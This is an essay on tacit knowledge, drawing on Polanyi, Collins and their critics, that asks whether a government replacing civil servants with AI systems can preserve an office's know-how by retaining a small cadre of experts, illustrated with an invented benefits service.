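# Collective tacit knowledge and whether a few retained experts can preserve an institution's know-how

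## What is tacit knowledge, and why would a government keep a few experts?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. People normally learn it by watching others, practising and being corrected. Explicit knowledge is what people have recorded in words, symbols or files, so others can use it without meeting them. The distinction matters to any government that plans to have AI systems do its officials' work, because when officials leave, their files remain but their tacit knowledge may be lost.

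Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes a definition that Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi gave in 1995, on which tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The words in brackets cover a real difference. Some know-how is unwritten only because nobody ever had a reason to write it down, and a patient interviewer could get much of it onto paper in a week. Other know-how might defeat any interviewer. (The sociologist Harry Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unsaid.)

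### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His best-known statement of it, which *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* quotes from his book *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell". His paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) already contains the argument behind the remark, which starts with the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by coordinating many small muscular acts. If asked how she does it, she may have no idea or give a wrong explanation, and then ride off without trouble. She must know how to perform those acts, since she performs them, but she cannot say what they are.

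Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. People can attend to a thing, or they can rely on it while attending to something else. The cyclist attends to the road and relies on her muscles. He thought that nobody can do both with the same thing at the same moment. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball, for example, misses the stroke. If he was right, this explains why experts often say little of use when they try to spell out their methods. They have to attend to details that they can use only while attending to something else. Polanyi did allow that outsiders can recover some of this knowledge. Motion studies identify some of the movements in a skill, and trainers can use the results, but the learner still has to find the knack of combining the movements.

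Similarly, most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but could not describe the friend's face well enough for anyone else to recognize the friend. Polanyi's professional example was diagnosis. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of each disease, but he thought the list was useless to a student who had not learned to apply it at the bedside.

Suppose that an assessor in a benefits office has read medical reports for fifteen years. The office manual, which may be entirely correct, tells her which conditions qualify and what evidence each one needs. One day she reads a family doctor's letter that meets all the requirements, but she phones the surgery anyway. When asked why, she says that the letter was rather short. It was, but a new colleague who made a rule of querying short letters would query the wrong ones. The assessor was comparing the letter with thousands of others, and its length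 was only the part of the difference she could put into words.

Offices train new assessors all the time without being able to put the whole skill into words. Polanyi's account of teaching explains how. He argued that teaching works only as far as the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and that this effort fills a gap the instructions leave. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not tell him. So besides a trainer with a good manual, pupils need real cases, or close imitations of them, and somebody at hand who can see when they have gone wrong.

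In all these examples, the knowledge belongs to one person. The cyclist could move to another country and still know how to ride. Whether a whole office's know-how can be moved in the same way is a separate question, and a lot of public money may depend on the answer.

### Keeping a few officials as insurance

A government that hands a public service to AI systems could let most of the staff go and keep a few experienced officials, a retained cadre, in case something goes wrong. Three kinds of trouble would justify the expense. The systems might fail, through an outage or unforeseen errors. They might drift from what elected authorities want; for example, parliament might change the purpose of a benefit while the software keeps weighing evidence according to the old one. Or the government might have to withdraw the systems, even if they were working well. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a conceptual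 paper on what AI systems leave behind, lists reasons for withdrawal that include political trouble, the departure of a vendor, regulatory action, public backlash, a notable incident and a reassessment of the costs.

The Dutch cabinet announced large cuts of this sort in October 2026. It plans to cut an estimated 25,000 full-time jobs in central government over several years, to save €3.5 billion a year from 2035 (Stan, 2026, *Dutch government jobs*). Police and defence are exempt, while some departments could lose 45 or even 60 percent of their staff. The measures include AI, fewer rules, fewer advisory bodies and shared desks, but the cabinet will not set its goals for AI until early 2027. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) puts the cut at about 15 percent of civil servants and describes the plan as perhaps the most ambitious attempt so far to shrink a state's payroll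 with technology. France, by contrast, is giving all its public employees an AI assistant but has said that it will not accept AI that replaces them.

In a letter to parliament of 9 October, which appears in 1848.nl's *Reactie op adviezen deskundige overheid* (2026), the Dutch cabinet wrote that a smaller government does not mean one with less of the core knowledge it needs. The pledge is general, and keeping a few experts would be one way to honour it. In a debate covered in Dagblad010's *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026), member of parliament Mohammed Mohandis asked the responsible state secretary what the government would stop doing once it had fewer officials. He was open to using AI to lighten their workload, provided that people's contact with the government did not suffer.

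A benefits system also went badly wrong in the Netherlands. Frimpong recounts that the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent, and that it counted dual nationality as a risk factor. The authorities wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. In 2021, after the algorithm had been switched off, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress payments. The affair gives some idea of how much work people face immediately after a system is withdrawn, but it doesn't test whether a few retained experts can preserve know-how, because the agency kept its human staff throughout.

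Frimpong also argues that removing a system does not bring back the human capacity it displaced. The organisation may be short of skilled staff, without their tacit knowledge, and less confident in human decisions than before. The paper bases this on older research about automation and on plausible mechanisms, but neither of its two cases documents such a loss.

Economists have started to treat the human reserve as an investment. In the model of firms and workers in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), keeping a worker who performs worse than the AI system engaged in the task lowers the firm's output today but builds the skill it will want when the system fails. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) argues that when insurers sell more AI liability cover without inspecting how people work alongside the systems, they do nothing to help buyers tell whether competence has been preserved. A ministry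 faces a similar problem, because a list of retained officials is easy to produce but is weak evidence of what they can still do.

### Checking, running and rebuilding

A government can keep a few experts for any of three jobs. The first is checking the AI system's work, which means reading its decisions, catching the wrong ones and noticing when the pattern has shifted. The second is running some of the work by hand, for instance deciding the most urgent claims during an outage. The third is rebuilding, which means training a full human workforce again after the government has given up the system. A group of experts might be good at any one of these jobs and fail at the others.

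Checking work and producing it call for different abilities. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) draws on a study of 19,265 descriptions of occupational tasks that separates execution, which is producing a first version of the work, from evaluation, which is judging whether the work is correct and fit for use. The study did not measure anyone's skill, so it cannot show how often people have one ability without the other. But an official may spot a bad refusal letter at a glance and still take all afternoon to write a good one. Another may decide individual claims well and never notice that the system has begun to refuse too many claimants with the same illness.

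Checking also involves more than one ability. Gan and Gan report that between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8 percent, while the number of reviewers more than doubled. Area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews and help reach a decision, increased by only 31.9 percent, and each one's load rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. A count of everyone assigned to checking would not have shown this strain, because the number of reviewers grew faster than submissions.

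A good checking record can also mislead if officials earned it with the help of software. Gan and Gan describe an organisation whose staff review work with an automated checker, and whose written policy is that experienced people will take over whenever the checker is unavailable. They point out that including those people on a process diagram doesn't show that they can still find the errors unaided. In their numerical illustration, an organisation with an excellent checker detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works. The organisation therefore sees little reason to pay for practice and provides none, and it detects only 21.5 percent when an interruption begins. With a less informative checker, it would have detected 86.8 percent in normal times and 75.0 percent when an interruption began. These figures come from a model with chosen inputs, not from measurements of a real office,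 but they show that detection rates with and without the checker can move in opposite directions.

Running an operation requires recent practice at the work itself, as regulators of dangerous trades have long assumed. Under the United States rules that Gan and Gan cite, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. An official who had spent five years reading an AI system's decisions would not meet a comparable requirement for deciding claims.

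If Polanyi was right about the gap that instruction leaves, rebuilding would also require the cadre to sit beside beginners as they worked through cases, probably in the same months it was trying to keep urgent payments going. Some good teachers might also be poor checkers. A veteran can show beginners how to read a medical file and still be unreliable on rules that have changed twice since she last applied them.

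The other difficulty with rebuilding is time, since training that begins after the failure does not help the people whose claims come up in the meantime. Gan and Gan conclude that an organisation cannot treat a promise to retrain as a reserve. By their calculation, if new training needs four periods to take effect and an organisation loses 10 percent of its capability in each period, it must start with about 37 percent more capability than it requires.

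### An invented benefits service

A hypothetical but ordinary public service pays a benefit to people who are too ill or disabled to work. It employs 400 staff in 40 specialisms. AI systems take over its work, and the government keeps 12 of the 400.

Before the change, a claim began at intake, where staff took applications by post, by telephone and at a counter, and often had to work out what a claimant meant by a muddled form. Assessors then weighed the medical evidence. Hospital letters, family doctors' notes and the claimant's own account frequently conflicted. When something looked wrong, the assessor decided whether to refer the claim to the fraud team, whose investigators could do their job only if assessors were selective about what they referred. If a refused claimant appealed, appeals staff reopened the file and sometimes persuaded the assessor to change the decision before a hearing.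 A few officials dealt with the courts, learned which reasons judges would accept, and told the people who drafted refusal letters. Others kept in touch with the charities that help claimants with their forms. When a run of refusals looked strange, an adviser at one of the charities would ring someone she knew in the service, who would know which colleague to ask.

Much of what these people knew was tacit in Polanyi's sense, but that alone is not an argument against keeping 12 of them. Tacit knowledge held by one person stays in the service as long as that person does. If all the service's know-how was held this way, choosing the cadre is a sampling problem, and the government should look for 12 people who together cover the most important skills.

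The referrals to the fraud team may have arrived at about the right rate because assessors and investigators had spent years adjusting to one another through complaints, favours and returned files. If so, no assessor or investigator could have stated the threshold for a referral. Each may still have known part of it, so that keeping the right people would preserve the whole. Or the threshold may have existed only while both groups were at work and reacting to each other. The wider question is whether the knowledge of the 400 was the sum of what each person knew, which a good sample of them would preserve, or whether part of it was never held by any one person.

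## What separates relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge?

Whether a few people can take an office's know-how with them depends partly on why nobody wrote it down. People can tell a secret in a sentence, but they learn to balance on a bicycle only by practising, and they keep their manners up to date only by living among other people. Harry Collins based his classification of tacit knowledge on differences like these, after decades of studying scientists who were trying to copy one another's equipment.

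### Lasers and sapphire

Collins's first study, published in 1974, examined scientists learning to build the TEA laser, a new design of gas laser that American laboratories already had working. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, recounts that Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build it. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and everyone who copied the laser had learned some crucial part of how to build it through personal contact and discussion.

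One of the builders, Bob Harrison, knew that the wires from the top capacitors to the top electrode had to be short. His were short by his own standards, but the laser would not work. To make them short enough, he had to mount the large, heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame above the bench. Physicists later worked out that the inductance of these wires was the crucial variable and settled on a maximum length of 8 inches (20 cm), a figure that newcomers could then read.

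The second study concerns the measurement of a material's quality factor, or Q, which indicates how long an object made of it will ring after being struck. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, and a team at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire for about 20 years. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) states that nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million before the summer of 1999.

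To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and records how fast the vibration dies away. Friction in the thread, a poor clamp and leftover air all drain energy from the crystal, so mistakes nearly always make the Q look too low. A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow group then spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a crystal Checkhov had left behind, until he checked his notebooks and told them it was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him, because they had watched him work. He came back in June 1999, and after another week they measured a Q of over 100 million. One of the Glasgow group later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

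Checkhov had shown the Glasgow group how to hang the crystal on a much shorter loop, using fine silk thread instead of their piano wire. He pumped out the chamber for half as long as they did, saving the best vacuum for the final runs. The thread also needed a trace of grease, though nobody could specify how much, and he sometimes added it by running the thread across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow group thought the main lesson was patience. They used to accept a figure after a morning's work if several runs agreed, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

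Collins attributes only part of the 20-year delay to missing tacit knowledge. The Cold War had kept the two sides apart, some Western scientists doubted the results, and the Russians let others suspect that they had special crystals. In July 1999, an Australian group reported that it had replicated the results independently, using tungsten wire, so scientists can sometimes reinvent what nobody has taught them. One visiting expert was enough for Glasgow, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to preserve a skill with a few experts. But Checkhov was still doing the work himself and was teaching trained physicists, whereas a benefits official who had to rebuild a workforce would be teaching beginners.

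Neither study gives much support to the idea that some knowledge could never be written down. In the sapphire case, Collins found no transfer of the deepest sort of tacit knowledge, because the two groups already shared a broad language of science. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, he says that much of what the laser builders lacked was tacit "for no deep reason".

### Eight meanings of "cannot"

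In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit. Relational tacit knowledge stays unsaid because of how particular people deal with each other, somatic tacit knowledge because of how human bodies and brains work, and collective tacit knowledge because of how societies work. He also calls them weak, medium and strong, according to how hard they are to put into words.

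People normally pick up tacit knowledge through personal contact, but contact with a teacher also helps them learn explicit knowledge. A service that trains recruits by seating them next to experienced staff may be passing on a great deal that it could have written down.

Polanyi said that people know more than they can tell, but "can" is ambiguous, so Collins ranks eight meanings of "cannot". The strongest is logical, as when nobody can have a cake and eat it. The second is scientific principle, which rules out travel faster than light. The third is logistic principle, which rules out storing every possible game of chess because the memory would have to be bigger than the universe. Logistic practice covers things that people know how to do but could never find the resources for, such as accelerating a person in a rocket to 280,000 kilometres per second. Technological impossibility covers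 things that would need a new principle nobody can yet foresee, and Collins's example is a rechargeable car battery with the energy density of petrol. Technical competence covers problems that known principles should be enough to solve, such as the Rosetta Stone before scholars translated it. The seventh meaning is the limits of the human body, which stop anyone running a mile in two minutes. The last is contingency, as when someone cannot tell because it is a secret.

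### Relational tacit knowledge

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could tell each other but, for various reasons, don't. Collins admits that the category is mixed and divides it into five kinds.

Some relational tacit knowledge is concealed. Laser scientists told Harry Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. Other relational knowledge is ostensive, meaning that a teacher can point to it but a description in words would be unmanageably long. An example is the right film of grease on a silk thread.

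Logistically demanding knowledge stays tacit because it would cost too much to write out. Collins imagines an old warehouseman who knows where everything is but could not list the contents of the store. If someone shows him a broken part, he will walk to the shelf that holds a new one. The company could replace him with numbered racks and a good catalogue, but as long as he is reliable, it may be cheaper to leave things as they are.

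Mismatched saliences occur when an expert is willing to tell but misjudges what the learner already knows. For example, the Moscow team's book contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short loop of thread. A reader could easily take the drawing as schematic, and the team could not have known that anyone would.

Unrecognised knowledge is hidden from the expert as well. Some early laser builders copied the short top wires of existing designs without knowing that the length mattered. Thornton objects that this is hardly knowledge, since nobody was paying attention to the length. He may be right that "knowledge" is the wrong word, but a laboratory that stopped copying the old design would still end up without a working laser.

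Any single piece of relational knowledge can be made explicit if somebody notices it and makes the effort. Collins thinks that, at least in practice, all of it can never be made explicit at once, because people will always keep secrets and misjudge their listeners, and there will always be things nobody has noticed yet. A service that interviewed its departing officials at length would therefore save a lot but still miss some of what it needed, and it couldn't know in advance which part.

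Several critics think the category is badly drawn. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, calls it an interloper because if one person knows something and doesn't tell another, the knowledge is explicit for the first and the second is simply ignorant of it, so it is tacit for neither. Soler and Zwart (2013), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, question the category's definition and suggest a new name to fit the principle they think really separates it from the other two. They also raise the possibility of sub-types, one of which points to a kind of individual, intellectual tacit knowledge that seems to have no place in Collins's scheme. They recommend that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should say for whom and when.

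That last recommendation addresses much of Taber's complaint, and a service about to lose its staff would benefit from adopting it. A handover note about which doctors' letters to query may be explicit for a colleague of ten years but nearly useless to a recruit.

### Somatic tacit knowledge

Polanyi thought that cyclists cannot say how they keep their balance, but he also gave a formula for it. A rider who begins to tip over must steer into a curve on the side of the fall, and the radius of the curve, r, should vary with the speed v and the angle of imbalance α:

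r ∝ v² / α

To stay upright, a cyclist who is tipping twice as far needs a curve of half the radius, and one going twice as fast needs a curve of four times the radius. Nobody can ride by working this out, because the bicycle would fall over before they finished the calculation. Collins suggests that on a small asteroid, where gravity is so weak that falls are slow, people could ride by following an instruction booklet, much as they assemble flat-pack furniture. On Earth their brains and reactions are too slow. He calls this somatic-limit tacit knowledge, meaning that the instructions exist and a fast enough machine could follow them, but humans can't.

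Somatic-affordance tacit knowledge depends instead on special properties of the body that other materials may not share. Collins uses chess to show the difference. IBM's Deep Blue beat grandmasters largely by calculating further ahead. Humans could calculate that far too if they had a hundred years for each move, so only their speed stops them from winning this way. But grandmasters mostly play by recognising patterns, which may depend on the physical make-up of the brain. Building a machine that plays the same way might be possible in principle but hopeless in practice, like building a moon rocket out of ice.

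He sees no deep mystery in either case. A body is a complicated mechanism, and in principle science can describe what it does and engineers can reproduce the results, even if they need different means. He thinks people who are impressed by how hard cycling is to explain have confused a fact about human beings with a fact about knowledge.

Thornton replies that Collins has changed the subject from what a person knows to the task itself. A robot that balances by Polanyi's formula does not change how a human cyclist knows how to ride, yet on Collins's account it makes the cyclist's knowledge less tacit. This objection matters for a retained cadre because software that processes claims well does not make officials any better at processing them. A government that wants people to take over again from the software needs the know-how in a form that people can use.

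### Collective tacit knowledge

Balancing a bicycle is much the same everywhere, but riding one through traffic is different in Amsterdam, London and Delhi. At a busy junction, a cyclist has to catch a driver's eye in a way that gets her across safely without inviting an unwanted response. In China in 2005, Collins was in a car whose driver crossed a fast urban highway and left it by the on-ramp, forcing oncoming cars to pass on either side. The Chinese passengers took no notice. Collins tries to sum up both Chinese and Italian driving as a matter of collective responsibility, but he says that Chinese habits would not work in Italy, so his summary alone would not enable someone to drive in either country.

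Dancing divides in a similar way. In an episode of *Star Trek*, the android Data sees some dance steps once and repeats them perfectly. Collins accepts this, because a fast enough machine would not have the human learner's somatic limits. But Data then improvises just as well, and Collins thinks this is a mistake in the story, because whether a new step is clever, ugly or dangerous depends on the fashion, the partner and the place.

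His other examples are about how much error to accept. A typist copying a damaged manuscript must decide how many mistakes to correct and how long to spend on them, depending on who wants the copy and why. He makes the same point about a master baker in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but he thinks they cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable.

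One reason no one could write all this down is that, as Ludwig Wittgenstein argued, rules do not contain the rules for applying them. To follow the rule that one should not walk too close to other people in the street, a person must know what counts as too close. That varies with the circumstances, and she would need further rules to recognise the circumstances, and so on.

The other reason is that societies change. Collins imagines trying to list every possible exchange in English in which the question and the answer are each 100 characters long. With about 100 characters on a keyboard, there are 100²⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible combinations, far more than the roughly 10¹²⁵ particles he estimates are in the universe. Even if somebody had managed it in the 1940s and thrown out all the nonsense, the list would sound archaic today. Someone in touch with the living language would have to keep revising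 it, so the list would still depend on that person's skill.

Collins classes making collective tacit knowledge explicit as a technological impossibility, meaning that he sees no foreseeable way to do it. In his reply to reviewers, he explains that people won't get there by small steps from what they know now, though some genius might explain it tomorrow. His book is slightly inconsistent on this point, since one passage describes his strongest claims as mostly matters of technical competence, which is one grade of impossibility weaker. He was also writing in 2010, and it would take evidence to establish how much of this knowledge AI systems have since absorbed from human writing.

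If Collins is right, collective knowledge goes out of date, unlike the ability to balance on a bicycle. People proverbially never forget how to ride, but a native speaker who loses touch with her language gradually falls behind as it changes. Collins infers that the knowledge is located in society and that individuals draw on it by taking part, although Taber doubts that it can exist anywhere except in individuals. Retained officials would still live in their society and keep up with its general manners, but they could easily lose touch with the judges, doctors and claimants they used to deal with.

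All these examples concern whole societies, but Amidon (2022), in *Troubling the Tacit*, applies the term to a single crew of firefighters in training. On video, the crew kept stopping for 5 to 30 seconds during a search, and they could not explain why. When Amidon matched the sound to the pictures, the pauses coincided with radio messages from the incident commander, and the firefighters then said they had been stopping to hear. In Collins's terms, that habit looks like unrecognised relational knowledge, because they could describe it once somebody pointed it out. Amidon also credits the crew with collective tacit knowledge, because they guessed without being told that the commander meant to replace them, and worked out a reply together. The crew may well have had know-how that no member had alone, but Collins's argument about traffic and language doesn't establish this. That claim needs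 separate evidence about crews.

### Sorting the skills of the benefits service

Collins insists that the three kinds are usually found together and feel alike to the learner. He complains that one reviewer treated a master craftsman's skill as an example of the relational kind, when any craftsman has all three. A new assessor in the benefits service who gradually improved over months beside a colleague couldn't tell whether she had just picked up a trade secret, trained her eye or absorbed a standard of fairness, and her colleague probably couldn't either.

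The table sorts eight of the invented service's skills by the main reason why each stays unsaid. Some of the placings are debatable.

| Skill | Main kind | What one retained person could carry away |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which details make fraud investigators look twice | Relational (concealed) | All of it, if she is willing and free to tell |
| Spotting an altered medical certificate | Relational (ostensive) | Nearly all of it, if she keeps some specimens to point at |
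| Finding old paper files in the basement | Relational (logistically demanding) | All of it, until somebody moves the files |
| Knowing that one hospital writes "stable" about patients who have stopped treatment | Relational (mismatched saliences) | All of it, but she may mention it only when a beginner gets such a case wrong |
| Letting claimants describe a bad day before asking what they can do, out of habit | Relational (unrecognised) | The habit, for as long as she goes on interviewing |
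| Typing up a claim at speed while the claimant talks | Somatic | Her own speed, if she keeps in practice; beginners must train their own fingers |
| Sensing that a doctor's letter is odd | Somatic, with a collective part | Most of it, but tuned to the letters doctors wrote while she was reading them |
| Judging how many small errors a decision may contain before someone must redo it | Collective | The standard that held when she last dealt with claimants and judges |

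The assessor's feeling about letters is the hardest to classify. Collins counts the brain as part of the body, so he would presumably call her skill somatic, as he does the grandmaster's. It seems odd to group a judgement about medical evidence with balancing on a bicycle, and this may be the individual, intellectual knowledge that Soler and Zwart find missing from his scheme. Whichever category it belongs to, retaining her preserves it only for the type of claim she knows.

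For several of these skills, keeping a person is an expensive way to keep the knowledge. A few weeks of cataloguing would record what is in the basement, and a folder of annotated specimens would teach people a good deal about altered certificates. The hospital's use of "stable" is harder to record because the official who knows about it needs a beginner in front of her to explain it, which is a reason to have her teach before the other staff leave. If the service moves the interviewer to a desk where she checks an AI system's decisions, it will probably lose her habit without anybody noticing, even though it still employs her.

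The threshold for referring a claim to the fraud team is not in the table because it may not fit any of Collins's kinds. Part of it is relational, since assessors and investigators could have told one another more than they did, and part is collective in his sense, since it draws on what people in that country regard as suspicious. The rest lay in how the two teams had adjusted to each other, and a retained assessor would keep only her own side of that. She would know when she used to refer a claim, but she might not know how much her judgement had depended on the investigators sending back the weak ones.

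## Can a group know something that none of its members knows?

No official in the benefits service knew the threshold for referring a claim to the fraud team, but the service as a whole may seem to have known it. Collins argues that a whole society can know something that none of its members knows. His critics reject this view, and even if he is right, a government would need a further argument before applying it to one of its offices.

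### Collins's case for the collectivity

Collins calls his position Social Cartesianism. René Descartes drew a sharp line between humans, who have minds, and animals, which he took to be machines. Collins bases his line on social life, because he thinks humans can absorb a language and a culture and adjust what they do to the setting, while animals and machines cannot. He allows for borderline cases such as chimpanzees but thinks the distinction still holds.

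He doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. In social life people have to judge what is appropriate, by standards that vary with the setting and keep changing.
2. People keep up with these standards by taking part in the society, and anyone cut off from it gradually loses touch.
3. If people can have a piece of knowledge only while they stay connected to a society, then the knowledge is located in the society.
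4. So individuals merely share in knowledge that belongs to the collectivity.

Collins compares people to parasites that feed on the culture of the collectivity as fleas feed on the blood of large animals. If they stop feeding, their knowledge degrades. A person shut in a room in the morning will still speak fluently in the evening, but Collins calls the individual a "temporary and leaky repository" of what the collectivity knows. For readers who dislike the sound of a group mind, he suggests thinking of all the brains linked by speech as one large neural network. A single brain is also a collection of separate cells, and he sees nothing special about the skull as a boundary.

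Manners vary and change, but Taber doubts that this makes knowing them a special kind of knowledge. He thinks all human learning beyond a fixed response to a stimulus requires some interpretation. One of Collins's examples of merely mechanical learning is the galley slave who rows to avoid the whip. Taber replies that slaves who have learned to row could overpower their master and row for their own benefit. If Taber is right, knowing how to behave at a busy junction differs only in degree from knowing how to row.

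The claim that isolated people lose touch is plausible, though Collins illustrates it with a work of fiction, H. G. Wells's "The Country of the Blind", in which a community cut off for fourteen generations has lost the names for things people see. The claim is also ambiguous, because a person can lose touch without forgetting anything. Collins describes a weakening match between what the person knows and what the collectivity now knows. An emigrant who comes home after 30 years may remember the old slang perfectly, but other people have stopped using it. Similarly, a retained official could keep applying the standards of ten years ago with complete consistency.

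Taber mainly objects to locating the knowledge in society. He rejects the comparison of people to parasites on the collectivity, because a dog can live without fleas but a society cannot exist without its members, and their brains are its only source of knowledge. He prefers to compare people to the cells of a body, which contribute to the whole as well as drawing on it. He also finds the neural network a poor comparison. Neurons pass signals to one another directly, whereas a person has to turn a thought into words or gestures that somebody else must interpret, so brains are connected only intermittently and imperfectly. Taber accepts that people can pool their knowledge like the pieces of a jigsaw, or prompt ideas in one another that none would have had alone. But he maintains that each piece and each new idea is always in somebody's mind.

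In an earlier reply to other reviewers, Collins compared the social to Newton's gravity, which had evident consequences though nobody could see or touch it. He uses society to explain what people can do and doesn't claim to explain society itself. He also conceded that something was "not quite squared-away" in treating knowledge as a kind of stuff while holding that only humans know things. In the book he recommends locating knowledge in the collective because it is the most economical perspective. That may be a good enough reason for a sociologist, but a government can't use it to work out what it would lose if particular people left.

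### Turner's alternative

The philosopher and social theorist Stephen Turner thinks that Collins has made an old mistake. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people routinely confuse the collective with the social. They offer evidence that people interact, and conclude that a group possesses something as a group. His longer treatment in *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013) sets out the kind of reasoning he objects to, which comes to this:

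1. People manage to communicate and work together.
2. They could not do so on explicit rules alone, so they must rely on something tacit.
3. So they must all have the same tacit framework.

Turner objects to the last step. Each person may need something tacit without everyone needing the same thing. For many people to acquire the same framework, they would need a way of copying it that was far more reliable than speech, which people misunderstand all the time. He considers mirror neurons as a possible mechanism. These brain cells fire both when someone makes a movement and when she sees another person make it, but they can copy only what is visible, and only imperfectly. Millions of people have watched Tiger Woods swing a golf club, and none of them has reproduced the swing exactly.

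Turner replaces the idea of a shared framework with habits and feedback. People form their own habits through their own histories, while training, other people's reactions and common rituals push those habits towards similar results. Only the outward behaviour becomes similar, so two assessors who always reach the same decision may get there in different ways. In a later conversation, *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner, 2025), he puts more weight on the physical objects people share. Someone who fits a standard screw relies on knowledge built into it by makers she will never meet. Staff in a benefits office probably rely on a claim form in a similar way.

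Turner's argument is strongest against the view that members of a group carry identical copies of something. Collins need not hold that view, since in his account individuals lose knowledge and fall out of date. Turner's requirement that sharing be free of error is also a demanding one. Still, Turner can explain why drivers in one city behave alike by referring only to the drivers, their habits and the traffic, with no need for a collective object.

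If he is right, a service's know-how consists only of its officials' habits, so in principle it loses nothing as long as all of those habits survive. But a government that keeps 12 of 400 officials loses the habits of the other 388, along with the feedback that corrected the 12 who remain. Without investigators to send back her weak referrals, the retained assessor might become too suspicious or too trusting. Her habits might also stay the same while fraudsters change their methods.

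It would be hard to guard against this by listing the important habits beforehand. In the interview with Shove and colleagues, Turner recalls a Chinese head of department who fell silent during their conversations. Turner assumed he had been unclear and repeated himself more forcefully, which met with more silence. A travel guide eventually explained that the silence meant disapproval. Turner concludes that people discover a practice only when something goes wrong, or when someone explains why it is going wrong. Assessors and investigators who had got on smoothly for years would have had few chances to discover their own practices in this way.

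Turner's view is more encouraging about rebuilding. New staff would not have to acquire whatever was in the heads of the people who left. They would need habits that produced acceptable decisions, and judges, doctors and claimants would still be there to react to bad ones. *Tacitness in Practice Theory* gives the example of American Indians, who became skilled riders with perhaps little or no help from European traditions of horsemanship. But they had horses to practise on, and they did not have to learn while unpaid claims piled up, as new staff would. Turner also accepts Polanyi's observation that equipment and a little training are not enough to start a scientific tradition where there was none. Similarly, many countries that copied Anglo-American constitutions did not get the liberal governments their drafters had hoped for. So know-how can be hard to move even if it consists entirely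 of individual habits.

The dispute therefore matters less than one might expect to a government choosing a cadre. Collins would expect isolated officials to fall behind because they were no longer immersed, and Turner's account implies the same because nobody would be correcting them.

### From a society to an office

People who doubt that a cadre could preserve an institution's know-how may be tempted to borrow Collins's conclusion:

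1. Some knowledge is located in a collectivity and not in its individual members.
2. A public service is a collectivity.
3. So some of the service's know-how is not located in any individual official.
4. So a few retained officials cannot preserve it.

Even if Collins is right about the first line, "collectivity" means something different in the second line. Collins uses it to mean a society or a language community, and a retained official would be as immersed in hers as before.

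In a footnote, Collins himself is reluctant to extend the idea to a working group. In Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation aboard ship, each team member does part of the work of fixing the ship's position. Collins thinks this looks more like a division of cognitive labour than collective cognition. A benefits service, with its 40 specialisms, is much more like that team than like the English language.

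Language also differs from office work in how much people's knowledge overlaps. A dozen English speakers stranded on an island would have nearly all the grammar and most of the everyday vocabulary between them. Their English would drift from everyone else's, but they would not forget how to talk. If an office's know-how were like that, a dozen people could easily preserve it. Keeping only a few officials is risky mainly because officials know different things, which is nearly the opposite of the situation Collins describes.

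One might reply that a service is its own small language community. Collins argues in *Language as a repository of tacit knowledge* that a community's practices form its language, but that an individual can acquire the language and the practical understanding that goes with it without taking part in all the practices. An appeals officer who has spent years talking to assessors may understand much about medical evidence. This helps the case for a cadre, since 12 well-chosen people might understand many more than 12 jobs. The reply has more force over time, because once AI systems did all the work, no colleagues would be weighing evidence or interviewing claimants, and the cadre's talk about those jobs would increasingly be about the past.

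So the argument against the cadre also needs the premise that the service had group-held know-how, meaning things its members could do together that their separate skills and the general culture would not supply. That is a factual claim about particular offices. Turner's objection doesn't refute this claim, because habits that work only in combination are still individual habits. Philosophers have not settled who the knower is even in science, where teamwork is common. *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* (Uygun Tunç, 2023) describes the question as recently disputed.

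The final step, from "no individual" to "no small group", also fails. Taber gives the example of a head of state and a military commander who each hold one of the two keys needed to launch a missile, so they can launch it only together. He considers this a trivial sense in which a group has something its members lack, but it shows that two members may be able to do what none can do alone.

### Who gains from calling knowledge tacit?

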